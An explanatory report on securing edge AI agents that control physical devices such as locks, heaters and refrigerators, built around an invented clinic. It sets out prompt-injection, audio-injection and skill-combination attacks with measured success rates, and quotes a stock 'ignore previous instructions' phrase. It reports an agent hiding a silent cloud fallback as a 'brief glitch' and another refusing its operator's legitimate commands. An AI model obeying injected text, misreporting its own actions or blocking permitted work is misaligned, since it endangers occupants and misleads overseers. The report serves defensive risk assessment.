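# Edge AI agents as cyber-physical systems: how connected devices, networks and credentials raise the risk, and how to assure a deployment

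## How an AI agent connected to devices differs from a chatbot

An edge AI agent is an AI system that runs on or near the equipment it serves. It reads sensors and messages, chooses an action, sends a command to a device and reads the sensors again, repeating this loop without a person approving each cycle. Such agents run smart-home hubs, answer drivers in cars and steer robots. A chatbot may use the same large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), but it only produces words, which have no physical effect until someone reads them and acts on them. An agent connected to a lock or a heater can operate it without anyone reading the command first, and most of the extra risk comes from this.

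### The terms

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, uses "edge AI" for AI that makes its decisions on or near the device that produces the data, such as a phone, an industrial controller or a diagnostic machine. Organisations want this for speed, for lower bandwidth, to keep data on site, and to keep equipment working when the connection drops. The Centre calls edge AI "often hybrid", meaning that the device processes data locally but relies on a cloud service for updates, coordination or fallback.

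*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an edge deployment can combine local control with cloud processing. The agents ran on a desktop computer, an Android phone and a small Intel machine in a home. Commands to the lights and switches stayed on the local network, while calls to commercial language models crossed the internet. When the researchers sent the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could hold, the software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone. A buyer who is told that an agent "runs on the edge" therefore knows where control happens but still has to ask where the data goes.

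*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, defines an agent as a system that relies on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The system also includes tools, outside data sources, memory and some way of planning, and its designers expect it to work without continuous human attention.

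An AI agent connected to equipment becomes part of a cyber-physical system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* defines this as a system that integrates computation with physical processes, so that both determine its behaviour. Predicting what such a system will do therefore requires knowledge of the physical process, such as how fast a room cools, as well as the code.

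NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology defines the basic terms for the equipment. A sensor measures a physical property and passes the value on. A controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch, motor or lock, turns the command into a physical change. Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the office IT that handles documents and accounts. NIST counts building automation and door access systems as OT, so a clinic with networked heating and an electric lock already runs it.

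A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a device or service that a command is allowed. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something that it will read.

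Safety and security are different properties, though specialists in one often use the other word loosely. In guidance on AI in operational technology, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies reserve "safety" for physical safety, meaning that the equipment does not harm people or property. Security means that nobody can read, alter or block the system without authority. Either can fail without the other. A stranger who copies a security camera's footage breaches security but injures no one, and a software bug can cause a safety failure by leaving a heater running all night. When devices are on the network, a single command can turn a security failure into a safety failure. Security measures can also make a system less safe, as when an electric lock stays shut during a fire because it cannot verify a login. NIST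 rejects any security measure that impairs safety.

### An invented clinic

In this invented example, an agent runs on a small computer in a clinic's back office. It receives data from a thermometer in the medicine refrigerator, a camera in the corridor, and the facilities mailbox, where the landlord, suppliers and repair firms write about the building. It can control the refrigerator's setpoint, the heating and the lock on the side door. The medicines must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The agent sends about 20 commands a day, or about 7,300 a year.

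To do this, the clinic's agent holds three credentials: a token that works for every device in the building, a password for the mailbox, and a key to a language model in the cloud. Its use of the cloud model makes it a hybrid of the kind described above.

Suppose a boiler engineer emails a clinic to say he will come at seven, before the staff arrive. If all goes well, the agent turns the heating down so that the boiler is cool enough to work on, waits until the camera shows a man with a toolbox, and opens the side door. A clinic would want this because nobody has to get up early to let the engineer in, and each connection has a sensible reason on its own.

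### Once round the loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighter pilots as repeatedly observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a cycle known as the OODA loop. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier applied the loop to AI agents and found ways to corrupt every stage. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their instruments, because fooling a radar required physical interference. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI agents have let untrusted parties into the loop, since other people write much of what the agents observe. Their examples come mostly from the web, but an agent connected to devices has the same problem and several others.

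The first difference is in who can supply the input. A chatbot receives what its user types, and the person typing is normally the person it is meant to serve. An agent connected to devices may also take input from a camera, a microphone or a mailbox. Anyone in the room can affect what the camera or microphone picks up, and anyone who has the address can write to the mailbox. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that listen, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions that are easily confused: what the sound was, and whether it carries any authority. A system can transcribe a sentence perfectly without knowing who spoke, whether the speaker was addressing it, or whether that person may give it orders, so better speech recognition does not answer the second question.

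People can also physically reach an agent's sensors. Patients walk past a clinic's camera every day, whereas a chatbot's hardware sits in a data centre that its users never enter. Laskov (2026), in *Infect a smart home network to control and spy on everything*, summarises how the researchers Nicolas Nino, Timothy Minning and Le Guan used physical access to attack Matter, a shared standard that lets smart-home devices work together. An attacker who is briefly in the building takes the credentials from one device and replaces it with an impostor, which gives the attacker lasting control and surveillance without the occupants noticing. The seven weaknesses the researchers found are in the standard itself, so switching to another brand of device may not help.

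When the agent decides what to do, the physical process sets its deadline. A chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer only mildly annoys its user. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protection relay, which cuts off a faulty section of a power grid and works on a 4-millisecond cycle. One technique for detecting faked recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so if it ran inside the relay's loop, 3,750 to 5,000 cycles would pass before it produced a result. The clinic's deadlines are longer, but a slow model could still miss them. A refrigerator with its door ajar may take minutes to leave its temperature range, and a cold building takes hours to warm.

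Losing the connection is a related problem. When a chatbot goes offline, its users come back later. When the clinic's agent loses its cloud model, the refrigerator keeps warming or cooling, so someone must have decided beforehand whether the agent falls back to a smaller local model, leaves the last settings in place or hands control to the staff. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that time offline delays security updates and human oversight. When Zhan and colleagues cut the Wi-Fi to their phone-based agent, it could not receive commands or send audit records for the short time before a backup link came up. Any record of what it had done just before the cut arrived late.

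The biggest difference between a chatbot and an AI agent connected to devices is that the agent can act on the physical world, where some mistakes can't be undone. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, delete it or ask again. An agent that wrongly unlocks a side door can lock it again, but someone may already have come in, and some vaccines lose their potency if an agent lets them freeze even once. *AI có thể đánh thức những lỗ hổng trong thiết bị IoT*, a Vietnamese news report in Kiến Thức, describes similar harm from attacks in October 2026 on the cooling systems of hundreds of French supermarkets. Temperatures in cabinets at many of the shops rose as high as 50 °C, and the spoiled food cost millions of euros. Within a month, similar systems in seven European countries were attacked. The report adds that there is no evidence the attackers used AI.

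Actions that can't be undone are a bigger problem when they happen quickly. Zhan and colleagues point out that a forged "unlock" command takes effect before any human supervisor could step in. Raghavan and Schneier likewise warn that the faster any agent's loop runs, the less time there is for checking.

An agent that acts unattended also needs standing credentials, which it holds all the time. The clinic's agent may need to correct the refrigerator at three in the morning, when nobody is there to type a password. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or protects poorly. The clinic's token gives access to every device in the building, so someone who copies it can command the lock directly, without going through the agent.

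Finally, the agent senses again, and its readings now reflect its own earlier actions. Suppose a nurse restocks the refrigerator and the thermometer shows 9 °C. The agent lowers the setpoint from 5 °C to 3 °C. Ten minutes later the reading has barely changed, because bottles cool slowly, so the agent lowers the setpoint to 1 °C. A few hours later, the cabinet settles at 1 °C, below the permitted range. The thermometer was accurate throughout, nobody attacked the system, and each decision seems reasonable given the reading that prompted it.

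The refrigerator's own thermostat would have worked despite that delay, because its makers designed for it. The agent adds a second control loop on top of the thermostat's. NIST describes nested loops like this as a normal feature of control systems, and control engineers choose the outer loop's timing carefully. A language model that reads one temperature at a time does not have such timing built in.

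Information the agent stores between turns can mislead it in a similar way. Wang and colleagues note that wrongly attributed or malicious information may persist and shape later decisions. If the agent records in March that a contractor may enter out of hours, it may rely on that note to open the door in June, when nobody remembers where the note came from. A chatbot with a memory can also carry an error forward, but the result is still text that somebody reads.

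### Parts that used to be separate

Before the clinic had an agent, its mailbox, camera, refrigerator thermostat and door lock were separate, so an intruder who got into one did not gain access to the others. Someone could email a request to open the side door, but the email could not open it. The receptionist who read the email would have had to act on it, and would have thought the request odd.

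The agent takes the receptionist's place and connects every input to every actuator. With three inputs and three actuators, there are nine possible routes from something the agent reads to something it controls. The clinic wanted perhaps four of these: thermometer to refrigerator, email to heating, email to lock, and camera to lock. It also got a route it never asked for, from email to the refrigerator, because the same model reads the mail and sets the refrigerator's temperature.

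The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the general problem in terms of the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. Every component an agent uses adds to that surface, and the components are connected. Their example is a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets into one minor tool that the agent uses, acquires the agent's permissions through it, then alters contracts and approves payments. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program with high privileges that acts on behalf of a party who has none. The attack is hard to spot because the trusted agent did perform those actions, so the records look normal. In the clinic, the log would accurately show that the agent unlocked the side door at 02:10,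 but this would be of little help to an investigator.

David C's planning assumption is that when a model's output triggers tools, a successful prompt injection could have the same impact as giving the attacker those tools directly. The clinic's designer should therefore treat anyone who can write to the facilities mailbox as someone who might operate the lock, unless something other than the model prevents it. The mailbox is probably the least guarded thing the clinic owns, because it exists to receive messages from strangers.

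### How much of this is new

Industrial control engineers have dealt for decades with machines that obey unauthenticated commands, equipment that drops off the network and field devices that passers-by can tamper with. Zhan and colleagues write that many of the weaknesses they found are well known from robotics and from SCADA, the systems that supervise pipelines and power lines from a central control room. According to NIST, operational technology (OT) used to be isolated and run on specialised hardware, until low-cost standard networking replaced the old equipment and connected OT to outside networks. The devices often last 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office computers, and many cannot encrypt their traffic or even require a password.

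The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) attributes the poor security of household and small-business devices partly to cheap manufacture and partly to makers that have since gone out of business.

Even the confusion of data with commands is an old problem. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) traces it to telephone switches that took control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could affect the switch by whistling into the phone. The fix was a separate channel for control signals, which became standard in the 1980s. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that organisations should handle AI security within their existing cyber security work, since AI systems are IT systems and face most of the same threats.

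This view is right about the underlying connections and credentials. The French supermarkets lost their stock with no sign that AI was involved, and a clinic that uses one token for all its devices has a problem whether an agent or a twenty-line script holds it. Zhan and colleagues expect established remedies such as authenticated messages to carry over directly to the network that an agent uses. But old weaknesses may become more dangerous to ignore. In a warning reported by The Irish Times, Anthropic expects small AI agents to be far more willing than human attackers to put in the effort of breaking into large numbers of neglected devices.

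Conventional control systems are designed on the assumption that commands come from programmed components with fixed abilities. Zhan and colleagues argue that a language model breaks this assumption in two ways.

An AI agent can mistake the content it reads for instructions, a weakness that an ordinary thermostat lacks because it doesn't process text. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection, and they resemble SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing the form's contents to the database separately, as data it will never execute. David C argues that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single stream of text, and nothing in the model marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to read. Developers can train a model to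 prioritize its operator's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

According to CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, a language model can also give different responses to the same input, because engineers usually build randomness into its output. An agent's behaviour varies further with whatever else is in the model's context and with changes in its surroundings.

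Zhan and colleagues tested their home network by sending forged messages over it. Afterwards, the agent that coordinated the others began to treat all traffic on that channel as suspect and refused real commands from its operator until a person vouched for them through a separate messaging app. A programmed controller would have applied the same rule to every message, whether that rule accepted the forgeries or rejected them. The agent's suspicion was not unreasonable, but an operator who needs the heating off now cannot plan around it, and a test that the agent passed last week is weaker evidence of how it will behave this week than it would be for a thermostat.

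Because of this unreliability, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, and the five-country guidance on agents recommends limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Controlling the clinic's heating might meet that standard on a mild day. Controlling the medicine refrigerator and the side door does not, at least as the clinic has set them up, because there is no safeguard between the model's choice and the device. Whoever approves the installation has to remove the agent's control of those two devices or add a safeguard.

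## Listing what the agent can reach and tracing the paths

Whoever approves the clinic's agent needs to know all of its connections before deciding which to cut or guard. An agent's reach is every device, command and data source it can access through its credentials and its place on the network, and it is usually more than the agent's job requires. Finding it takes four steps: listing the parts of the system, recording who can influence each one, recording what each credential gives access to, and drawing the result as a graph that marks every path from an untrusted input to a physical action. An untrusted input is anything the agent reads that someone other than its operator could have written, altered or staged.

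### What goes on the list

Many organisations already keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components so they can be checked for known flaws. This doesn't help much in working out what an agent can reach. Dutta and Moharir (2026) point out in *AgentRiskBOM* that an SBOM may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can email an outsider without approval. They described 13 open-source agents in their own inventory format, which records tools, side effects, memory, credential scope and approval rules. Then they checked how many of 14 risk categories a reviewer could notice from each kind of document. An ordinary SBOM exposed 10.5% of the applicable categories, an AI-specific version 20.9%, and their own format 100%. The 100% means little, because they also chose the categories and designed the fields. The low scores are easier to believe,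 since an SBOM has no field for what a program may do.

For an edge agent, the list should cover inputs, actuators, network links, credentials, stored memory, add-ons and update channels. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds firmware, AI models, datasets and configuration files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding the agent's standing instructions, the initial contents of its memory, and its tool servers. Tool servers are separate programs that provide functions for the agent to call and can give the model new instructions while it runs. The proposal is a concept with no agreed standard or software, so a clinic would probably keep its list in a spreadsheet. The invented clinic's list might look like this.

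| Item | Who can influence it | What it opens or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator thermometer | Anyone who opens the refrigerator or handles the sensor | The reading the agent acts on |
| Corridor camera | Anyone who walks past | The image the agent checks before opening the side door |
| Facilities mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Requests about heating, repairs and visits |
| Refrigerator setpoint, heating, side-door lock | The agent, and anyone who holds the building token | Medicines, room temperature, entry |
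| Building token | Anyone who can get into the agent's computer | The three devices above, plus the front door, the intruder alarm and the ventilation, which the agent never uses |
| Mailbox password | Anyone who can get into the agent's computer | Reading mail, and sending it in the clinic's name, which the agent never does |
| Link to the cloud model, and its key | The model's provider | Every decision the agent makes |
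| Stored notes | Anyone whose message or image led to a note | Later decisions |
| Add-ons | Their developers | Nothing yet, as the clinic has none |
| Update channels | The makers of the agent's software, the lock and the refrigerator | The software on each device |

The middle column takes the most thought. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats everything that enters the model's context as having one or more sources, including stored memories and text the agent wrote itself. At any moment a source is either authenticated, such as a logged-in user, or unauthenticated, such as an outside file, a web page or a user who has logged out. If the clinic's stored note that lets a contractor in out of hours came from an email, the email's sender is a source of that note, even though the agent wrote it. The stored notes therefore get the same entry in the middle column as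 the mailbox.

The last column lists every command a device or service would accept from the credential, whether or not the agent ever sends it. The clinic's agent has no reason to touch the intruder alarm, but somebody who copies the agent's token can switch the alarm off. The agent might also do so if an attacker's email persuaded it to and its software let it send the command. Narrow, short-lived credentials shorten this list, but somebody has to write the list first to see what to cut.

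### Drawing the graph

Each item on the list becomes a point on the graph, and an arrow between two points means that the first can affect the second. Tracing the paths means starting from each outsider and following the arrows until they end at an actuator. One path in the clinic runs from a stranger to the mailbox, to the model, to the lock. A slower one runs from the stranger to the mailbox, to the stored notes, and months later to the model and the lock. A third runs from an intruder to the agent's computer, to the token, to the front door. No instruction to the model can block this third path, because it bypasses the model.

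*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of tracing for software agents. The program reads an agent's code and settings and draws a graph of which components call or send data to which others. It adds known weaknesses and the agent's built-in safeguards to the graph, then looks for routes from an outside entry point to a dangerous operation such as running code. For each route, it writes an attack, places it in a realistic multi-turn conversation, and runs the agent to see whether the attack works.

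In five widely used coding agents, AgentLens found an average of 14 candidate paths per agent and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in total, about 63% of the number of paths. Twelve of the reported issues have official vulnerability numbers. In another program, Langflow, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while an auditing tool that only reads code found none that could be triggered.

Roughly a third of the paths traced on paper did not work when the researchers ran the agent, which is a reason to test them. But a single failed attempt is a weak reason to delete a path, because a language model may respond differently next time. In the clinic, a path should stay on the graph until something other than the model blocks it.

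Lv and colleagues' method needs the agent's source code, prompts and permission settings, which the buyer of a commercial product rarely has. It also covers only software outcomes, such as stolen credentials or altered code. The clinic can still draw a coarser graph by hand, which takes an afternoon with ten rows in the table.

### The "1 device" exercise

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security offers a shorter exercise, which also works as a check on the longer list. Take one real edge AI device and answer four questions:

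1. What decisions does the device make autonomously?
2. What inputs influence those decisions?
3. What happens if the device fails or an attacker compromises it?
4. What fallback exists if the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted?

The clinic's agent sets the refrigerator's target temperature and the heating level, and decides when the side door opens. The thermometer, camera, mailbox, stored notes and cloud model's output all influence those decisions. If the agent fails, the medicines could freeze or spoil, the building could go cold, or a stranger could walk in. An attacker who compromised the agent would also gain access to the front door and the alarm through the token.

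The fourth question covers two situations, and the clinic is ready only for the first, in which the agent stops. The refrigerator's thermostat then carries on at the last setpoint, the staff can work the heating by hand, and the side door has a key. This is a decent fallback unless the last setpoint was unsafe, such as 1 °C. In the second situation, the agent is still running but nobody trusts it, so the staff have to take away its control, most obviously by cancelling its token. If the alarm company's monitoring service relies on the same token, cancelling it would also cut off the alarm, and a receptionist alone at seven in the evening might reasonably hesitate to do that.

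The Centre uses the answers to set priorities. Weak inputs call for better detection and integrity checks. If the consequences are severe and the fallback is weak, the system needs safety mechanisms, a divided network and a way for people to override the device. The clinic needs both sets of measures because its inputs and fallback are weak and the consequences are severe.

The Centre also asks organisations to sort their systems into three tiers (safety-critical, business-critical and operational) and leaves them to set the boundaries. The refrigerator is safety-critical because a patient could receive a vaccine that no longer works. The side door probably is too, at least when someone is alone in the building. Heating looks business-critical, since a cold clinic has to send its patients home, and sorting the facilities mail is operational. But as installed, the agent uses one model and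 one token for all these jobs, so the whole agent belongs in the top tier. The clinic would have to either apply its strictest checks to software that files invoices or separate the jobs.

### Counting the paths

The clinic's agent starts with nine paths, one from each of its three inputs to each of its three actions. If the clinic installs a seemingly minor add-on that reads the repair firm's booking calendar, the model gains a fourth input and there are 4 × 3 = 12 paths, including one from that calendar to the medicine refrigerator. The total is the number of inputs times the number of actions, so a single new input or action adds several paths. The cloud provider and the software makers can also influence all three actions, but these totals leave them out because the clinic has chosen to trust them.

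Splitting the agent in two reduces the number of paths. In the version with three inputs, one agent gets the thermometer, the setpoint and the heating, and the other gets the camera, the mailbox and the lock. Each agent has its own credential. The refrigerator agent has 1 × 2 = 2 paths and the door agent has 2 × 1 = 2, so the total falls from nine to four.

The split means that an email can no longer turn the heating down for the boiler engineer, so somebody has to do that by hand. The path from the refrigerator thermometer to the heating is useless, because a refrigerator's temperature is a poor guide to the building's. The clinic could put the heating on a timer instead, which would leave three paths.

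The agents also have to be properly separate. If the door agent can send messages to the refrigerator agent, the camera and the mailbox again lead to the setpoint and the heating, and the total returns to eight.

A formula from Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, a study of agent add-ons, relates the number of paths to the risk. They define the risk of one path as the probability that the agent follows it multiplied by the probability that following it ends in harm. If *N* paths have an average risk *r*, the chance that at least one of them causes harm is roughly

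1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

With an invented *r* of 1%, this gives 8.6% for nine paths, 11.4% for twelve and 3.9% for four.

Xie and colleagues offer this as an accounting approximation and do not claim that real failures are independent. The clinic's failures are not independent, because one model handles every path. Its paths also differ greatly in risk. Anyone in the world can start the path from mailbox to lock, which ends with an open door. If that path has a risk of 5% and every other path 0.1%, the formula gives a total risk of 5.8% for all nine paths and 5.3% for the four that remain after the split. The split removes more than half of the paths but lowers the total risk by only about half a percentage point. The formula also ignores how bad each outcome would be, which is another reason not to treat the number of paths as a risk rating.

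### Add-ons that are harmless alone

The calendar add-on is what developers call a skill, a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user installs to give an agent a new ability. Security reviews mostly examine skills one at a time, but an agent can use all its installed skills in the same session. Two 2026 studies measured what these reviews miss.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) profiled each skill by eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting programs, and listed ten forbidden combinations. For example, reading files and sending data out together make it possible to steal data. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, 651 matched no forbidden combination by themselves. Those 651 skills make 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22%), the two skills together completed a forbidden combination.

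The 22% figure is far too high an estimate of the danger because the software assigned capabilities by matching patterns in text. A skill whose documentation said "no API keys needed" could count as handling credentials. A person then reviewed 200 of the flagged matches with help from two language models. After weighting for how common each combination was, about 18% held up, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%. The researchers project that roughly 4% of all the pairs carry a real risk, which would still be about 8,600 pairs in one registry. Only one person did the review, and that person saw the models' verdicts first, which may have influenced the result.

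They also tested whether models act on a dangerous combination, in which the agent downloads a script from the internet and runs it. When asked outright to do this, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands for the whole sequence in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight of nine, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. They then tested six models from other companies, keeping the request the same and changing only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The static analysis identified which parts of the combination were present but did not predict behaviour, which depended on the model and the request.

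Xie and colleagues defined a combination by what one skill passes to the next, which might be a target that one skill finds and another acts on, an endorsement, or a remark that a later step mistakes for permission. They built 150 paired cases of the target-finding kind, some of them about controlling devices, and counted a run as harmful only if the acting skill changed the target that the finding skill had found. Across nine models, the finding skill alone never caused harm, and the acting skill alone did so in 1.4% of runs. With both installed and an ordinary task description that did not tell the agent to chain them, 33.6% of runs caused harm. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

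The other two tests are closer to the risk from the clinic's mailbox. In one, a harmless-looking review skill endorsed a harmful add-on, and the average rate at which five models installed it rose from 1.1% to 83.9%. In the other, ten models had to approve or reject risky requests. They approved 15.7% when the background material was unrelated, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% after an advisory skill had given a favourable opinion without authorising the request. An email telling the clinic's agent that a visit is in the landlord's schedule could work in the same way, and may be enough to get the agent to open the door even though it neither orders nor authorises this.

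The two studies seem to disagree about whether the combination matters, mostly because they set different tasks. Wang, Qian and colleagues made an explicit harmful request, which a model could go along with without using any skills. Xie and colleagues gave the agent an ordinary task, and it could do little harm until one skill had supplied a target. They also built their pairs to fit together, so the 33.6% doesn't show what would happen with two skills picked at random. The 4% from the registry is a closer guide to that, although it counts pairs that could cause harm, whether or not they did.

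The method carries over to physical devices more easily than the numbers do. The clinic can write its own list of forbidden combinations, starting with "reads messages from strangers" plus "operates a lock", and check the agent's full set of abilities against it before installing anything. Wang, Qian and colleagues propose such a check at every installation, and the Rule of Two, which limits how many risky properties one agent may combine, follows similar reasoning. But none of the eight capabilities Wang, Qian and colleagues studied involved moving anything physical, and Xie and colleagues ran their device-control cases on simulated devices that only logged a change of state. Both studies looked at pairs of skills, whereas a real agent may have a dozen.

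Neither study could detect skills that combine through the physical process. For example, the clinic might install one add-on that saves electricity by raising the refrigerator's setpoint to 7 °C, and another that lets the back office get hot at weekends. Each stays within its limits, and they exchange no data. But in a hot enough room the refrigerator can't quite hold 7 °C, and the medicines go above 8 °C. The add-ons interact through warm air, which appears on no list of software capabilities, so whoever draws the graph has to know how the room affects the refrigerator.

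### How inventories go wrong

An inventory compiled from manuals and settings pages describes the system as its makers and installers intended it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that many devices ship with cloud services already switched on, so data may leave the building without anyone choosing to send it. This can be hard to notice. When the phone-based agent in the tests by Zhan and colleagues switched to a cloud model, the messages between the agents looked the same as before, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". In the network traffic, however, the researchers counted ten lookups of the cloud provider's address, compared with none in normal operation. An inventory based on the agent's settings would have listed it as local. Recording the traffic and comparing its destinations with the inventory, including while the agent is overloaded, can reveal connections that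 the inventory missed.

Old accounts are also easy to miss. The Centre tells organisations to look for machine accounts that stay active after the equipment they served has gone, human accounts that several systems share, and fixed passwords inside code or firmware. Suppose a heating contractor set up remote access to the clinic's boiler controls years ago, and the account still works although the contract has ended. A list that starts from the agent and works outwards will miss this account, because the contractor's route doesn't go through the agent. Someone also has to check which accounts each device accepts.

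Equipment the clinic already owns can also gain new AI features. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection, and that a vendor's lack of openness can hide functions that connect to the outside. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a contract that requires the vendor to describe every AI feature, state where the models run, and notify the customer if it finds signs that the AI could give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The customer should also be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A small clinic has little power to negotiate such terms, but it can ask these questions before buying and choose another lock if it gets no answers.

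CISA also wants the inventory to include whatever relies on the AI, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners count downstream use among the ways risk enters. If the clinic's cleaners start using the agent's door log to decide when the building is empty enough to set the alarm, an error in the log has a consequence nobody planned for. The agent hasn't changed, so only talking to the cleaners would reveal this.

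Even a correct list goes out of date. Dutta and Moharir tested whether software could detect changes to their agents' inventories by making 33 of them, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or turning off logging. Comparing the old and new versions identified all 33, but this method catches only changes that someone has recorded in the inventory file. If an overnight update adds voice control to the clinic's lock, the file won't show the new input until someone adds it. The Canadian Centre advises tying the inventory to change management, so that any new AI capability triggers a review. The clinic could read the release notes for every update and also redo the list on a fixed date, in case the notes left something out.

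## How inputs from the physical world and from messages become actions

The clinic's graph shows the thermometer and the mailbox as the same kind of input to the model, but they can lead to frozen vaccines in different ways. An injected instruction changes the agent's goal, whereas a false reading only gives the agent a wrong value. The agent then does what the clinic would want if that value were right. A second thermometer can expose a false reading but not an injected instruction, so the clinic needs a safeguard for each.

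### From the sensor to the command

Suppose the clinic's refrigerator is at 5 °C but its thermometer shows 9 °C, because the probe is faulty or somebody has warmed it. The agent's software passes the reading to the model, which concludes that the medicines are too warm and lowers the setpoint. The only error is in the measurement, since the model reasoned properly from the reading and the refrigerator carried out a valid command.

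Someone who controls the thermometer can only trigger the agent's normal responses to temperatures, so the clinic can check in advance what the agent does at readings from, say, −30 to 50 °C. A false reading might cause the agent to freeze the vaccines, but it should never cause it to open the side door.

An attacker injects an instruction by putting words where the agent will take them in, such as speech near a microphone, a sign in view of a camera, or text in an email, a calendar entry or the name of a device on the network. Software passes the words to the model along with the operator's instructions. If the model treats them as a request, it chooses a tool and sends the command with the agent's own credential, so the device has no reason to reject it. The attacker can request anything, and so can try to trigger every command that the agent's software will send. The clinic can't check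 every possible email the way it can check a range of temperatures.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two examples of false sensor readings in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically. Forged signals can make a robot's LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, miss an obstacle, and can make its GPS give the wrong position. The robot may then drive into something even though its plan reads sensibly, and a filter that checks the model's language won't detect the problem. Feng and colleagues add that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. Checking the readings protects against both, without anyone having to work out first which one happened.

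### Commands hidden in sound

A microphone picks up everyone in range, as well as televisions and loudspeakers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking. Some of their ten kinds of attack used sound that people can't hear. Others distorted the command until it resembled background noise, or used audible speech that listeners were unlikely to follow, such as a foreign language. The researchers tested the attacks on 11 audio models in a sandbox that recorded the tools each model tried to use without operating anything real. On average, 49% of the attacks succeeded.

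The attack success rate ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate does not show that it is safer, because it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody was attacking, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that often fails to understand speech will miss some of the attacker's commands too. The attacks also reduced the share of legitimate requests carried out correctly, from 76% to 25% across the 11 models.

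Liu and colleagues repeated some attacks with real loudspeakers and microphones. From half a metre away, average success was 69% with the source in front of the device and 28% with it at the side. They also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker. This is good evidence that the attack works outside a simulation, but they tested only one commercial phone and did not use it to control a physical device such as a lock or heater.

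An attacker can also tamper with a recording before the user gives it to an assistant. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered audio files in ways that listeners could hardly detect. Average success across 13 audio models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the intended misbehaviour. The altered files also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure download files and email out users' information without permission. The attacker needs access to the internals of the target model or a close relative of it. Attackers may have this access for an edge agent, because developers have often published the models that are small enough to run on site.

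To defend against the commands played in a room, Liu and colleagues built a filter that processes the sound before the model receives it. The filter splits the recording into the main voice and any second track, and blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It reduced the average success rate across the ten kinds of attack from 49% to 14%, although one kind of inaudible command still worked 34% of the time.

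The filter also blocks some legitimate requests. The researchers tested it with 200 harmless requests against each of six recorded backgrounds. It blocked at most 1.5% of them in a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A clinic's waiting room probably sounds most like the cafeteria. If the invented clinic added a microphone and its staff made 20 spoken requests a day, the filter would block about three of them at the cafeteria's rate. The agent could ask "Did you say that?" each time, but people asked this three times a day may start to answer yes without thinking.

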